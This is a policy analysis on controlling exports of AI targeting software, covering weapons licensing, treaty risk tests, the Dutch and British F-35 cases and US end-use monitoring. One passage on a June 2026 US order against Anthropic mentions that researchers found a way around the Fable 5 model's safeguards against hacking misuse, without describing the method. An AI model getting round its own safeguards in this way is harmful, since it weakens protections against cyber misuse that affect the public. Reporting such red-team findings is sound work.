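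The review can cover software in detail when the Pentagon wants it to. Some weapons contain "critical program information", which can include algorithms. The government may not offer such a weapon to a foreign buyer until a Pentagon office has approved a plan to protect it from tampering, and may not export it until tests show that the protection works. This is meant to stop the buyer from extracting American secrets, but the same procedure could make a sale depend on a log that the buyer cannot disable. The engineers involved would know how to test whether the buyer could disable it.

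Adding a nineteenth question would be even easier. In answering it, the staff could state who in the buyer's forces will approve the targets the system proposes, what that person will see, and what records will remain. The answers would not bind the buyer, but they would give the officials drafting the sale specific details to write into its terms.

### Delivery, updates and retraining

Unlike missiles, software can cross borders without a physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. A vehicle detector with 50 million weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 100-megabyte file that an engineer can send in seconds. SIPRI notes that authorities see much less of such transfers and have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

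When the buyer is a friendly government, smuggling is probably a smaller worry than the company sending a new version without anyone checking whether the licence still covers it. Suppose officials approved a program that recognises tanks, and a year later the ally wants it to find pickup trucks carrying fighters, which look much like trucks carrying farmers. Only the model's weights change and the interface stays the same, but the officers who review the targets it nominates now have a much harder job.

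For American forces, Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review to go through it again if its algorithms, missions, target sets or operating environments change enough to fall outside the original approval. The directive's clause on foreign sales contains no such rule. An export licence could add one by treating each new class of target as a new item that needs its own approval.

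The ally may also retrain the program on its own footage. Nothing leaves the supplier's country when that happens, so there is no new export to license, and the supplier can rely only on the terms the ally signed at the start.

Electronic warfare offers a precedent for controlling the data as well as the machine. A radar warning receiver depends on a mission data file, a library of the signals it must recognise, much as a targeting program depends on its weights. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's manual, the American database behind that file needs its own release approval for a specific country and weapon platform. In some sales the buyer gets the data and can reprogram the equipment at home, while in others the data goes to a facility in the United States that does the programming for the buyer. A supplier of AI targeting could likewise insist on doing the retraining.

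The precedent also has a weakness that would matter more for AI. The United States can deliver an electronic warfare system without the usual data-protection certificate if the buyer uses its own signal data. An ally at war, with thousands of hours of its own drone video, could likewise use its own data from the first day.

Updates give a supplier another chance to set conditions. When the US government sells revisions to a technical data package and the original transfer terms need updating, the new agreement must contain the complete current terms. If officials followed the same practice for targeting software, a supplier that had forgotten to require logs could require them in the agreement for the next version the ally wanted.

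### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

General-purpose models are harder to fit into this system. SIPRI accepts that armed forces can build off-the-shelf models into sensitive systems, and that controls cannot cover every transfer of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The ally may not receive a copy of the model at all, since its analysts could send their questions to a chatbot over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. Whether such access counts as an export came into question in June 2026.

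On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to Lawfare, such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would need. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, whether in the United States or abroad, and this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users on short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

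Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. MLex (2026) reports that the method came from Amazon researchers. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

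The letter rested on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for that worry, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but says that using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world is unprecedented.

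Lawyers also disagree about whether a user who sends a question to an AI model and gets an answer has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote access to software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. A Harvard Law Review essay considers an argument for the government based on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Access might then amount to a slow transfer of the model. But the rules on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay concludes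 that distillation is hard to treat differently. Lawfare, writing before the government had published its legal grounds, found the likely framework at least plausible on its face.

On June 26 the government exempted trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic said that it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's security concerns, and work with other companies on a common scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards.

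Neither the order nor these commitments covered how people used the models' answers. The order applied by nationality, so a careful intelligence officer in an allied army lost access on the same terms as a Chinese hacker. Still, the episode showed that a licence requirement could get commitments from an AI company in 18 days. A future licence could let allied forces use a model for targeting only through accounts that record each target and who approved it.

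The company would have to know when an ally was using its model that way. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns clients that people can reach a controlled model indirectly, through internal tools, autonomous agents or another vendor's software. An allied headquarters might use a mapping program that sends queries to an American model, whose developer might see only the mapping company's account.

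The process also left little opportunity to add such a condition. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. An ordinary licence application would have gone to the State and Defense departments, which know most about how allies fight.

### Should control lists name AI targeting?

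SIPRI argues for clearer export control lists. States have debated military AI for years without agreeing which uses are dangerous enough to justify especially strict licensing, so exporters have to guess. SIPRI suggests that states name those uses, possibly including integration into fully autonomous weapons, and explain when data and models count as "required" or "specially designed". States could also add entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make training data and models easier to classify. They could extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations, including in cases where AI might contribute to grave violations of humanitarian law.

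A control list entry would do most to preserve human judgment if it defined software by function, as a contract should. It could, for example, cover software that proposes or ranks people and objects for attack. Exporters would then no longer have to work out which listed item the software serves. The entry could also offer quicker licensing to products with a log that the user cannot disable, which would give companies a commercial reason to build one even for customers who had not asked for it.

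Much of the case against licensing draws on the June order. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It warned that the standard applied to Fable would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes an argument by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel that export rules were made for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a model produces endless new answers for users who may be anonymous. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, objected that the government had singled out one disfavoured company without publishing any criteria.

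These are good objections to controlling access to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but they apply much less to the vehicle-ranking program, which one known company sells to one known ministry in numbered versions. R Street's complaint about missing criteria supports a written entry, because an entry is a published criterion.

The commercial objection is harder to answer. An ally that dislikes one supplier's conditions can buy elsewhere or train its own model, and the supplier then loses both the sale and its influence. American policy already favours faster sales, at least for civil drones. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule to speed exports of American-made drones to foreign partners, under a 2025 presidential order. Asked in July whether his agency should write more rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national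 security".

If the main suppliers adopted the same entry, an ally would find it harder to avoid the control by buying elsewhere. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the natural forum, but it decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block the entry. Its statement for 2025 reports that a systematic review of both its lists continues. When the UK government updated its own military list to match Wassenaar's that year, it made only definitional and editorial changes to several entries, including ML21.

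Smaller groups of states can adopt export controls sooner than the multilateral groups can. In November 2025 the European Union added emerging technologies to its dual-use list without agreement from the multilateral groups, the first time it had done so, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Mayer Brown points to an American counterpart, a holding category in which the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish technical thresholds for AI models. If the United States and the EU wrote matching entries for targeting software, an ally that wanted to avoid a logging requirement could still buy from suppliers elsewhere or write its own software, but it would give up much of the Western market.

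## Risk assessment under the Arms Trade Treaty and European rules

A control list determines whether an exporter needs a licence, but officials also need a rule for when to refuse one. Germany, France, Britain, China and more than 100 other states have accepted such a rule in the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014. EU members also follow a Common Position on military exports. Both require officials to consider what a buyer might do with a weapon before approving the sale, and that depends partly on how the buyer's army approves its targets.

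Several of the exporters that matter most for AI targeting are outside the treaty. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 told the United Nations that it did not intend to. Israel has also signed but not ratified it, and Russia never signed. An American company that sells targeting software is therefore subject only to American law, unless it exports from a country that has joined the treaty.

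### Which AI systems the treaty covers

Article 2 of the Arms Trade Treaty lists eight categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 3 extends the export rules to ammunition that these weapons fire or launch. Article 4 does the same for parts and components, if the buyer could assemble a listed weapon from them. The treaty has no provisions on technology transfers, as Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2013) pointed out in *Futureproofing Is Never Complete* soon after states adopted the text.

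Armed drones are the easiest case to classify under the treaty. The treaty's first seven categories come from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting system. In July 2013 a group of experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended that states report armed drones to the register as combat aircraft or attack helicopters. The new definition covers unmanned aircraft "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets" with missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons, whether a pilot or a program chooses the target. An unarmed drone that finds targets for artillery probably falls outside the definition, even if its software has a larger role in choosing targets than an armed drone's does.

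Small drones that dive into their targets are harder to classify. Bolton and Zwijnenburg warned that a manufacturer could call one a munition rather than an aircraft. Article 3 would then cover it only if a listed weapon launches it, and states could disagree about whether a simple launch tube counts as one.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers guided missiles with automatic target recognition. The missile category in the UN Register of Conventional Arms starts at a range of 25 kilometres, but most shorter-range missiles are covered as munitions for a listed aircraft, vehicle or launcher. The recognition software is exported as part of the missile, so an official can assess the two together. If the company later sends better recognition software for missiles it has already delivered, the treaty probably does not apply, because it covers components only when they are exported in a form that makes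 it possible to assemble a weapon.

On any ordinary reading, the Arms Trade Treaty does not cover stand-alone targeting software. A program that ranks vehicles for an artillery headquarters is neither a weapon nor ammunition, and it would be hard to call it a component of a howitzer. But the treaty sets only a minimum. Article 5 encourages states to apply it to "the broadest range of conventional arms", and a government can add targeting software to its national control list without waiting for other states.

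### Should the treaty name autonomous weapons?

At treaty meetings in March 2026, the campaign coalition Control Arms asked for a discussion of these gaps. Its statement, *ATT Scope* (2026), warned that the treaty might not control autonomous weapons, directed-energy weapons and some uncrewed systems, because each state interprets the list of weapons for itself. That list has not changed since states adopted the treaty, and most of it dates from 1991.

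The opposing view is that the existing categories cover the platforms. Bolton and Zwijnenburg, who also want strict controls, argued that the register's definitions include unmanned weapons because nothing in them excludes such weapons. They preferred that states and campaigners insist on this reading in public, because amending such a young treaty seemed to them politically infeasible and possibly undesirable.

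Some unmanned weapons might fall outside the Arms Trade Treaty's categories even on a broad reading. The iRobot 710 Warrior, a ground robot that can carry a shotgun or a grenade launcher, is too light to be a battle tank and is not an armoured combat vehicle because it does not transport infantry. An unmanned boat that displaces less than 750 tonnes counts as a warship only if it can launch torpedoes or missiles with a range of about 25 kilometres. The treaty would still cover the gun on either machine as a small arm or light weapon, but a company could sell the gun separately.

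For most large platforms the broad reading seems right, since a tank without a crew is still a tank. Naming autonomous weapons would require a definition, which states have argued about in Geneva for 12 years. It could also give an exporter reluctant to apply the treaty an excuse to claim that these weapons were not covered before. The case for a new entry is stronger for small robots and boats, which are excluded by limits on weight or range that a broad reading cannot change.

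Neither approach would cover software that recommends targets to a person. During the 2013 negotiations, Peru delivered a statement, signed by 11 states, that called for adding "technologies" to Article 4 alongside parts and components. That change might have covered such software. The treaty's members can now adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus, though an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

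### Prohibitions and "overriding risk"

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty bans some transfers regardless of any benefit to the supplier or its ally. A state may not approve a transfer that would violate a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It also may not approve a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed against civilians or other war crimes.

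If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires a risk assessment in three steps:

1. The exporting state assesses whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether the buyer could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian law or human rights law. Terrorism and organised crime are on the list too.
2. It considers measures that could reduce the risks.
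3. It refuses the export if an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains.

The treaty does not define "overriding". On one reading, only the risk matters, so a state must refuse the transfer if serious violations remain likely after it has done what it can to prevent them. On another, the state weighs the risk against the good the weapons might do for peace and security. It could then arm an ally that it believes will probably commit serious violations, on the grounds that losing the war would be worse.

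Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law*, a white paper from a December 2025 seminar, says this ambiguity has allowed self-serving interpretations. Participants accused the United Kingdom in particular of defining "overriding" and "knowledge" more permissively now than it did during the negotiations. This is mainly the critics' view, since the speakers were anonymous and a group that campaigns on arms exports co-organised the event. The British F-35 case described below gives it some support.

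### A buyer that approves targets in seconds

Suppose an ally wants to buy 200 guided missiles. The licensing officer has credible reports that the ally's officers approve AI-generated targets in about 20 seconds each, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender. The ally wrote the targeting software itself, so no exporter needs a licence for it.

The officer can still take the software into account, because Article 7 concerns what the buyer could do with the missiles, and that depends on how its army picks targets. A missile that hits where it was aimed can still kill a family if the software chose the wrong house. The treaty therefore applies to targeting software indirectly, through the weapons used to carry out its recommendations. This indirect coverage is probably more useful than any change to the list in Article 2.

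The officer could infer from the 20 seconds that the reviewers have little time to consult independent evidence, so the strikes will be about as accurate as the software. The officer could not infer that the strikes are unlawful, because the time needed depends on the target and other staff may also have checked it earlier. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that there is a tank on live video, but not to establish that a particular man belongs to an armed group. The officer should find out what kinds of target the software proposes, what happens before the final approval and how often the software is wrong.

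If 4% of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject 1%, an army that receives 500 nominations a month would approve at least 15 wrong targets. These might include decoys, empty trucks, and cars full of people.

Article 6 probably would not stop the sale on this evidence. It requires knowledge that the buyer would use the weapons for the listed crimes, and a careless mistake is hard to describe as an attack "directed against" civilians. The officer would need something closer to proof that commanders knew they were striking civilians, or did not care.

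Article 7 has a lower threshold, but the violation must be "serious". The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) summarises how 20 member states interpret that term. Most of them count grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and war crimes as serious violations. A failure to take precautions violates humanitarian law but is not necessarily a grave breach or a war crime, so an officer in one of those countries might conclude that a 20-second review is unlawful but not a serious violation.

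One state gave a broader answer, which does not require intent and includes non-criminal conduct that becomes serious through "systematic repetition". Hurried approvals, repeated hundreds of times a week as a matter of policy, fit that description well. The same report could therefore lead one government to block the missiles and another to allow them. The guide will not settle the matter, because it is meant to describe national practice, not to establish an agreed interpretation.

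States also differ on what "facilitate" means. Some consider whether an item could enable or contribute to a violation even if nobody uses it directly in the act. That reading would matter if the ally were buying the targeting program itself from a country that had put such software on its national list. Such a program can contribute to a violation without firing anything, by supplying a weapon with the wrong coordinates.

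Another state told the working group that it looks at the buyer's record, including the nature, scale and effect of earlier violations. This record is useful if the buyer's army has used the same system in combat for years, but for an ally that has just bought its first AI system, the officer would have to rely on exercises and the design of the review process.

### When a promised procedure counts as mitigation

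The ally might respond by promising to change its procedure. Article 7 lists "jointly developed and agreed programmes" as an example of mitigation, and a review process that the two armies draw up together would qualify. But the officer must judge how much the change lowers the risk. A promise that a human will approve every strike does not lower it, because a human already approves every strike.

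A promise to have two officers check each target against a separate source could reduce the risk meaningfully if the ally has the officers. Before approving the export, the supplier can check whether the ally has trained them, whether the software keeps a log and whether the reviewers caught false target nominations in an exercise. If the ally has put off all of these steps until later, the risk is unchanged when the supplier makes its decision.

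The guide covers this timing problem in a question about how to reconcile the "long-term nature of risk mitigation" with the "instant nature of arms export decisions". For the 200 missiles, a supplier could license 50 at a time and make each new licence depend on the logs from the previous months. The ally would then have a reason to keep the promise as long as the supplier still had missiles to withhold. An ally facing an invasion might reasonably object that it needs all 200 now.

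Mitigation can also become an excuse, because a government that wants a sale can accept a weak promise, record that the risk has fallen and approve the export. France has long defended arms sales partly as a source of influence over its customers. According to the Geneva Academy, seminar participants saw little such influence in practice. In their view, continued deliveries did not improve Egypt's human rights record, and sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not moderate their conduct of the war in Yemen. A specific procedure with records might do better than general influence, but these cases are a reason to insist on evidence before delivery.

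### The European Union's "clear risk" test

The EU's Common Position dates from 2008, and the member states amended it in 2025. Its humanitarian-law criterion requires a government to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the equipment "might be used" to commit or facilitate serious violations (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, 2025). Officials do not have to believe that a violation will happen. The criterion also omits the word "overriding", which makes it harder to argue that strategic benefits can outweigh a clear risk.

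The European rules also cover more items, because they apply to everything on the EU's military list, including software specially designed for military use. The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025) includes licences for electronic transfers of software and technology in its definition of export licences. A German company that emailed the vehicle-ranking program to an ally would therefore need a risk assessment that the Arms Trade Treaty does not require.

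Under the guide, a buyer's certificate should at least describe the goods and their end use. It may also include a pledge to use the goods only in accordance with humanitarian law and consent to on-site inspection. The list of optional elements is open-ended, so a member state could add a term on target review without changing EU law. Other members would not have to follow, since the guide leaves them "fully entitled to apply their own interpretations" of the criteria.

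Under the treaty, a state that becomes aware of new relevant information after approving an export "is encouraged to reassess" the authorisation, and the EU guide uses the same verb. Neither requires a reassessment, so if an ally signed a careful review procedure in January and abandoned it in June, the supplier could leave the licence unchanged.

### F-35 parts in the Dutch courts

The Netherlands' highest court has ruled on that freedom. In 2016 the Dutch government granted a permanent licence to export F-35 fighter parts to several countries, including Israel. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the minister reviewed the licence and let deliveries continue. Oxfam Novib, the peace organisation PAX and The Rights Forum sued to stop the deliveries. They lost at first, but on February 12, 2024 the Court of Appeal found a clear risk of serious violations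 and ordered the government to stop the export and transit of the parts to Israel.

On October 3, 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's reasoning but kept much of the effect of its ruling. According to the Supreme Court's *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025), the minister had the power to reassess the licence but no duty to do so. Once the minister chose to reassess it, however, the mandatory criteria applied, and the minister could no longer allow use of the licence if there was a clear risk. The Court of Appeal had gone too far by judging the risk itself, so the Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to redo the reassessment under those criteria.

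The Dutch government made its first reassessment in November and kept Israel excluded. Its letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), noted that a ceasefire had begun a week after the ruling but said that one month was too short to judge whether it would last. Its *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026) reports that a second reassessment in mid-May had the same result and promises another within six months. PAX says in *Crucial victory* that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since February 2024.

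When members of parliament asked whether countries that receive parts from or through the Netherlands should also refrain from passing them on to Israel, the Dutch government said no, because the court's order did not cover exports to other countries. Parts can still enter the global F-35 supply pool. Software would be even easier to route through another country, since a partner could build a Dutch recognition model into its own product and export that product.

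The ruling also gives ministers a reason not to reassess licences, because they must apply the strict test only if they do. A supplier of AI targeting could remove this incentive by issuing licences that expire after a year. The ally would then need a new licence, which requires an assessment.

According to a Dutch government (2024) letter, the Court of Appeal also said that the state could in principle license F-35 parts again if Israel ended up at war with other countries or armed groups in the region, provided that the licence imposed a condition on Israel. So at least one court has accepted that a transfer condition might make an otherwise forbidden export lawful. It is less clear whether such a condition would work, because a part fitted to a jet flies wherever the jet does. A supplier of targeting software could at least limit the area in which the program operates.

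### The British exception for the F-35

Britain has kept its own "clear risk" test since it left the EU. On September 2, 2024, the government suspended licences for items that Israel might use in Gaza. According to the American Society of International Law, the government did so because it had determined that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. But it exempted F-35 components that went into the global spares pool. British parts make up about 15% of every F-35, Middle East Eye reports.

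The government argued that it could not withhold parts from Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme and damaging NATO's security. The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq challenged the exception in the High Court, which refused permission for a judicial review on June 30, 2025, after a four-day hearing in May. *Zac Sammour and Aliya Al-Yassin act in challenge to UK Government export*, published by 11KBW, the chambers of two of Al-Haq's lawyers, says that the judges considered withdrawal from the programme an acutely sensitive political issue for the executive, not the courts. They accepted that the government had not applied its ordinary licensing criteria, but called the exception a specific measure in an exceptional case.

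The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025) on November 12. Al-Haq's partner organisation GLAN says in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the decision ends the challenge in the British courts, and stresses that the judges never found the exception compatible with humanitarian law. They held that the question was not for a court to answer.

*Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal* (2025), by the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), reports that the appeal judgment describes the government as believing that reasons of international peace and security would outweigh any risk of Israeli violations, whatever its size. CAAT objects that this sets no upper limit on the risk. If a supplier reasons this way, the quality of an ally's target review cannot affect the supplier's decision, even if it learns that every approval took two seconds.

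The Dutch government (2025) also told parliament that the appeal court had taken too little account of the state's authority to shape foreign policy. The Supreme Court still required the minister to apply the clear-risk test. The two governments started from nearly the same test and the same aircraft, and the difference came largely from what their courts were willing to review. Even the Dutch court left the minister to judge the risk.

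AI targeting software might receive closer scrutiny than the F-35 did in Britain, because a supplier can usually cut off one customer without grounding anyone else's aircraft. That would change if several allies shared one targeting system. A government could then argue, as Britain did, that enforcing a condition against one member would endanger the rest.

### Nicaragua v. Germany

A third case is before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states. Nicaragua sued Germany on March 1, 2024 over its political, financial and military support for Israel. It accuses Germany of failing to prevent genocide and to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions, among other breaches. Germany supplied 31% of Israel's imports of major arms in 2021–25, second only to the United States, according to SIPRI figures in Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before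 the ICJ* (2026).

Nicaragua also asked for urgent measures while the case was pending. The court declined by 15 votes to one on April 30, 2024, as GPIL's *Nicaragua v. Germany* records. Law for Palestine, an advocacy group that supports the case, explains that the judges relied on Germany's account of its licensing system and of a sharp fall in the value of new licences since November 2023. A working risk assessment was therefore part of Germany's defence. The court also declined to drop the case, and it reminded all states of their international obligations when transferring arms to parties to a conflict.

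In October 2025 Germany filed preliminary objections, which suspended the proceedings on the merits. It argues that the two states had no established legal dispute when Nicaragua sued, and that some claims fall outside the period for which Germany accepts the court's jurisdiction. The objection that matters most for other suppliers relies on the Monetary Gold principle, under which the court may not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the responsibility of an absent state. Germany says the judges cannot find it at fault without first judging Israel, which is not a party. Nicaragua replies that the case concerns Germany's own conduct and duties.

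The hearings on these objections ended on September 10, 2026 (McIntyre, 2026, *Schrödinger's Breach*). Law for Palestine expects a ruling before February 2027. If the judges accept the Monetary Gold objection, it will be very hard to sue a supplier at the ICJ over an ally's targeting unless the ally is also before the court. If they reject it, they may eventually have to say what a supplier must do once it has reason to expect violations. That answer could matter even for exporters outside the Arms Trade Treaty, because the Geneva Conventions also bind the United States, Russia and Israel, and the duty to ensure respect for them is not limited to eight categories of weapon.

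## End-use monitoring after delivery

Through end-use monitoring, a supplier can send someone after delivery to check what a buyer is doing with a weapon, which a licensing officer has to predict. The United States runs two such programmes. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers commercial sales that the department licenses.

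The Arms Export Control Act requires monitoring that gives reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients comply with American terms on the use, transfer and security of their weapons. In practice, inspectors check where a weapon is and who holds it, but learn very little about how the recipient uses it.

### What Golden Sentry inspectors check

The Pentagon keeps its closest checks, called enhanced end-use monitoring, for a list of sensitive items. The list is not public, but it includes Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and Javelin anti-tank missiles, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) sets out the process. For a missile on the list, it works like this:

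1. The sales agreement includes a note on how the buyer must guard and account for the missiles.
2. Before delivery, American security inspectors visit the buyer's depot and certify it. The missiles may not go to an uncertified site.
3. Every year, US officials check the depot's security again and count the missiles by serial number.

The officials who make the yearly visits work in security cooperation offices at US embassies. Much of what the public knows about their work comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), one official describes checking the seals on missile containers at every inventory and examining the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

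Other equipment gets only routine monitoring. Each office must check at least one American-supplied item a quarter, and its staff do so during other work. On one visit, they watched mechanics service helicopters and then filled in a form that included a question about whether they had reported a potential violation. Another official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the buyer had moved them to a unit without American approval.

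Embassy staff must immediately report potential violations to the State Department, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency and the regional military command. The State Department investigates and must tell Congress promptly if a substantial violation may have occurred, and immediately if an unauthorised transfer has occurred.

### Blue Lantern and commercial sales

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme dates from 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Obtains Data on Arms Export End-use Monitoring*. Officials can check a buyer before granting a licence, before shipment or after delivery. They confirm that the buyer exists and ordered the goods, and that the goods arrived and are stored securely. The programme also covers technical data and services, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring*, so the department could use it to check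 a licensed targeting program.

The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which cases to check. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the department began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable, down from over a third the year before. Because officials choose suspicious cases, these figures do not show how often exports in general have problems.

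The most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Those parties would not answer fairly simple questions about a shipment. Many were probably private companies rather than allied ministries, but a ministry has much more reason to withhold its targeting records than a company has to withhold delivery receipts.

### Airstrikes in Yemen

Officials from both departments said in GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) that neither programme is intended to monitor how recipients use their weapons. During the war in Yemen, for example, the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from fiscal year 2015 to 2021, most of it sales, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022). Over the same period, the two countries led an air campaign in which, UN investigators found, dozens of strikes killed or injured civilians,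 including hospital patients, wedding guests and children on buses.

The Pentagon's manual requires embassy staff to report any sign that a buyer has used American weapons against anything other than legitimate military targets. Staff in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates never filed such a report, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any case of possible misuse.

The same agencies did investigate when equipment was reported lost or diverted, although dozens of strikes on civilians led to no special inspection. They sent officials to check claims that the Emirates had passed armoured vehicles to partners in Yemen, and they carried out a special inspection over claims that Saudi Arabia had dropped two anti-tank missiles by air and lost control of them.

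Officials gave GAO several reasons. The Pentagon has no mechanism for tracking how buyers use their weapons, and buyers are sovereign states that can decline to disclose it. Neither department had defined "misuse", and both said that a use that harms civilians is not necessarily misuse. That is legally correct, since a lawful attack can kill civilians. But without a definition, embassy staff had no test to apply, and the regional command did not know how they would get the information to apply one.

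In a later case, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. According to GAO, the State Department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. An ally that approved AI-generated targets in seconds could avoid a finding of violation for the same reason, unless its agreement specified how officers must review the targets.

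### Counting weapons in Ukraine

In Ukraine, monitors struggled even to count weapons. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on nearly $1.7 billion of equipment that required enhanced monitoring. Officials had not properly accounted for more than half of it, by value, according to The Washington Times. That does not mean it was missing. A Pentagon spokesman said there was "no credible evidence of illicit diversion" of advanced American weapons, according to ABC 17 News' *US did not properly track more than $1 billion worth of weapons*. But officials had not completed the records needed to determine whether any equipment was missing.

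There were too few Americans in Ukraine to inventory the equipment, which often went to the front within days. The Spokesman-Review quotes an official at the US office in Kyiv as saying "there is no safe method" of doing inventories there. The Pentagon had no policy for enhanced monitoring in a hostile environment until December 2022. It now lets a partner at war count its own weapons and report the results, and Ukrainian staff have used handheld scanners to read the barcodes.

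GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) also found problems with delivery records. Auditors compared 135 entries on a list of high-priority shipments with the Pentagon's main database. The database showed 71 of them as fully delivered, although the officers who kept the list were still waiting for confirmation. One cause was that the US Army marked equipment as delivered when it left the Army's depots. When auditors examined 12 records more closely, staff at the logistics hub in Poland could confirm only four of the transfers, and the quantities did not match in any of the four.

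Other countries also passed American weapons on to Ukraine. By April 2024 the State Department had authorised 217 such transfers, and GAO found that the Pentagon had limited ability to monitor them.

Software records might be easier to inspect in a war than missiles, because a copy of a targeting log can be stored in the capital or in a third country, while a missile has to be near the fighting to be useful. The Ukrainian arrangement is also a precedent for letting an ally at war collect the evidence itself, as long as someone else can check a sample of it.

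### What happens to the reports

By February 2025 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's tracking system listed 158 possible violations, most of them from the previous six years. The news or social media had revealed 12, and the recipients had reported 15 themselves. For 76 of the 158, the system had no information about the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with the department for more than three years.

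The State Department reported three violations to Congress between January 2019 and February 2025. One concerned poor security, and the other two concerned vehicles that ended up with a hostile armed group. None concerned how a recipient chose its targets. GAO made six recommendations, including written rules on what embassy staff should report and how to investigate it. The department agreed to all six, but GAO still listed them as open in April 2026.

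The United States tried to examine how recipients used its weapons. In August 2023 the State Department began a process for reviewing reports of civilian harm that might involve American weapons. Staff would establish whether civilians had been harmed and whether an American weapon was involved, then look for breaches of law or of the sales agreement, and then draw up a response. They expected to finish each case within two months.

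By April 2025 the process had received 634 reports, and staff had not completed a response to any credible case. Of those reports, 571 were still in the first stage, and work had not begun on 473 of them. Officials estimated that a full case took about 100 hours. If all 571 had needed that long, the five full-time staff would have taken almost six years to finish them. The process accepted reports only from US government personnel. The monitoring group Airwars had counted more than 8,000 incidents in Gaza alone.

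In December 2025 the State Department told GAO that it no longer ran the process, which no statute required and for which it did not expect to have the resources. A month later it said it still tracked civilian harm to inform its reviews of arms sales.

### Executive Order 14383

On February 6, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14383, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*. It directs officials to use foreign purchases to build American arms production, and to favour buyers that invest in their own defence, occupy important territory or contribute to US economic security. The order calls for a catalogue of weapons that officials should encourage allies to buy, and for a task force to promote sales.

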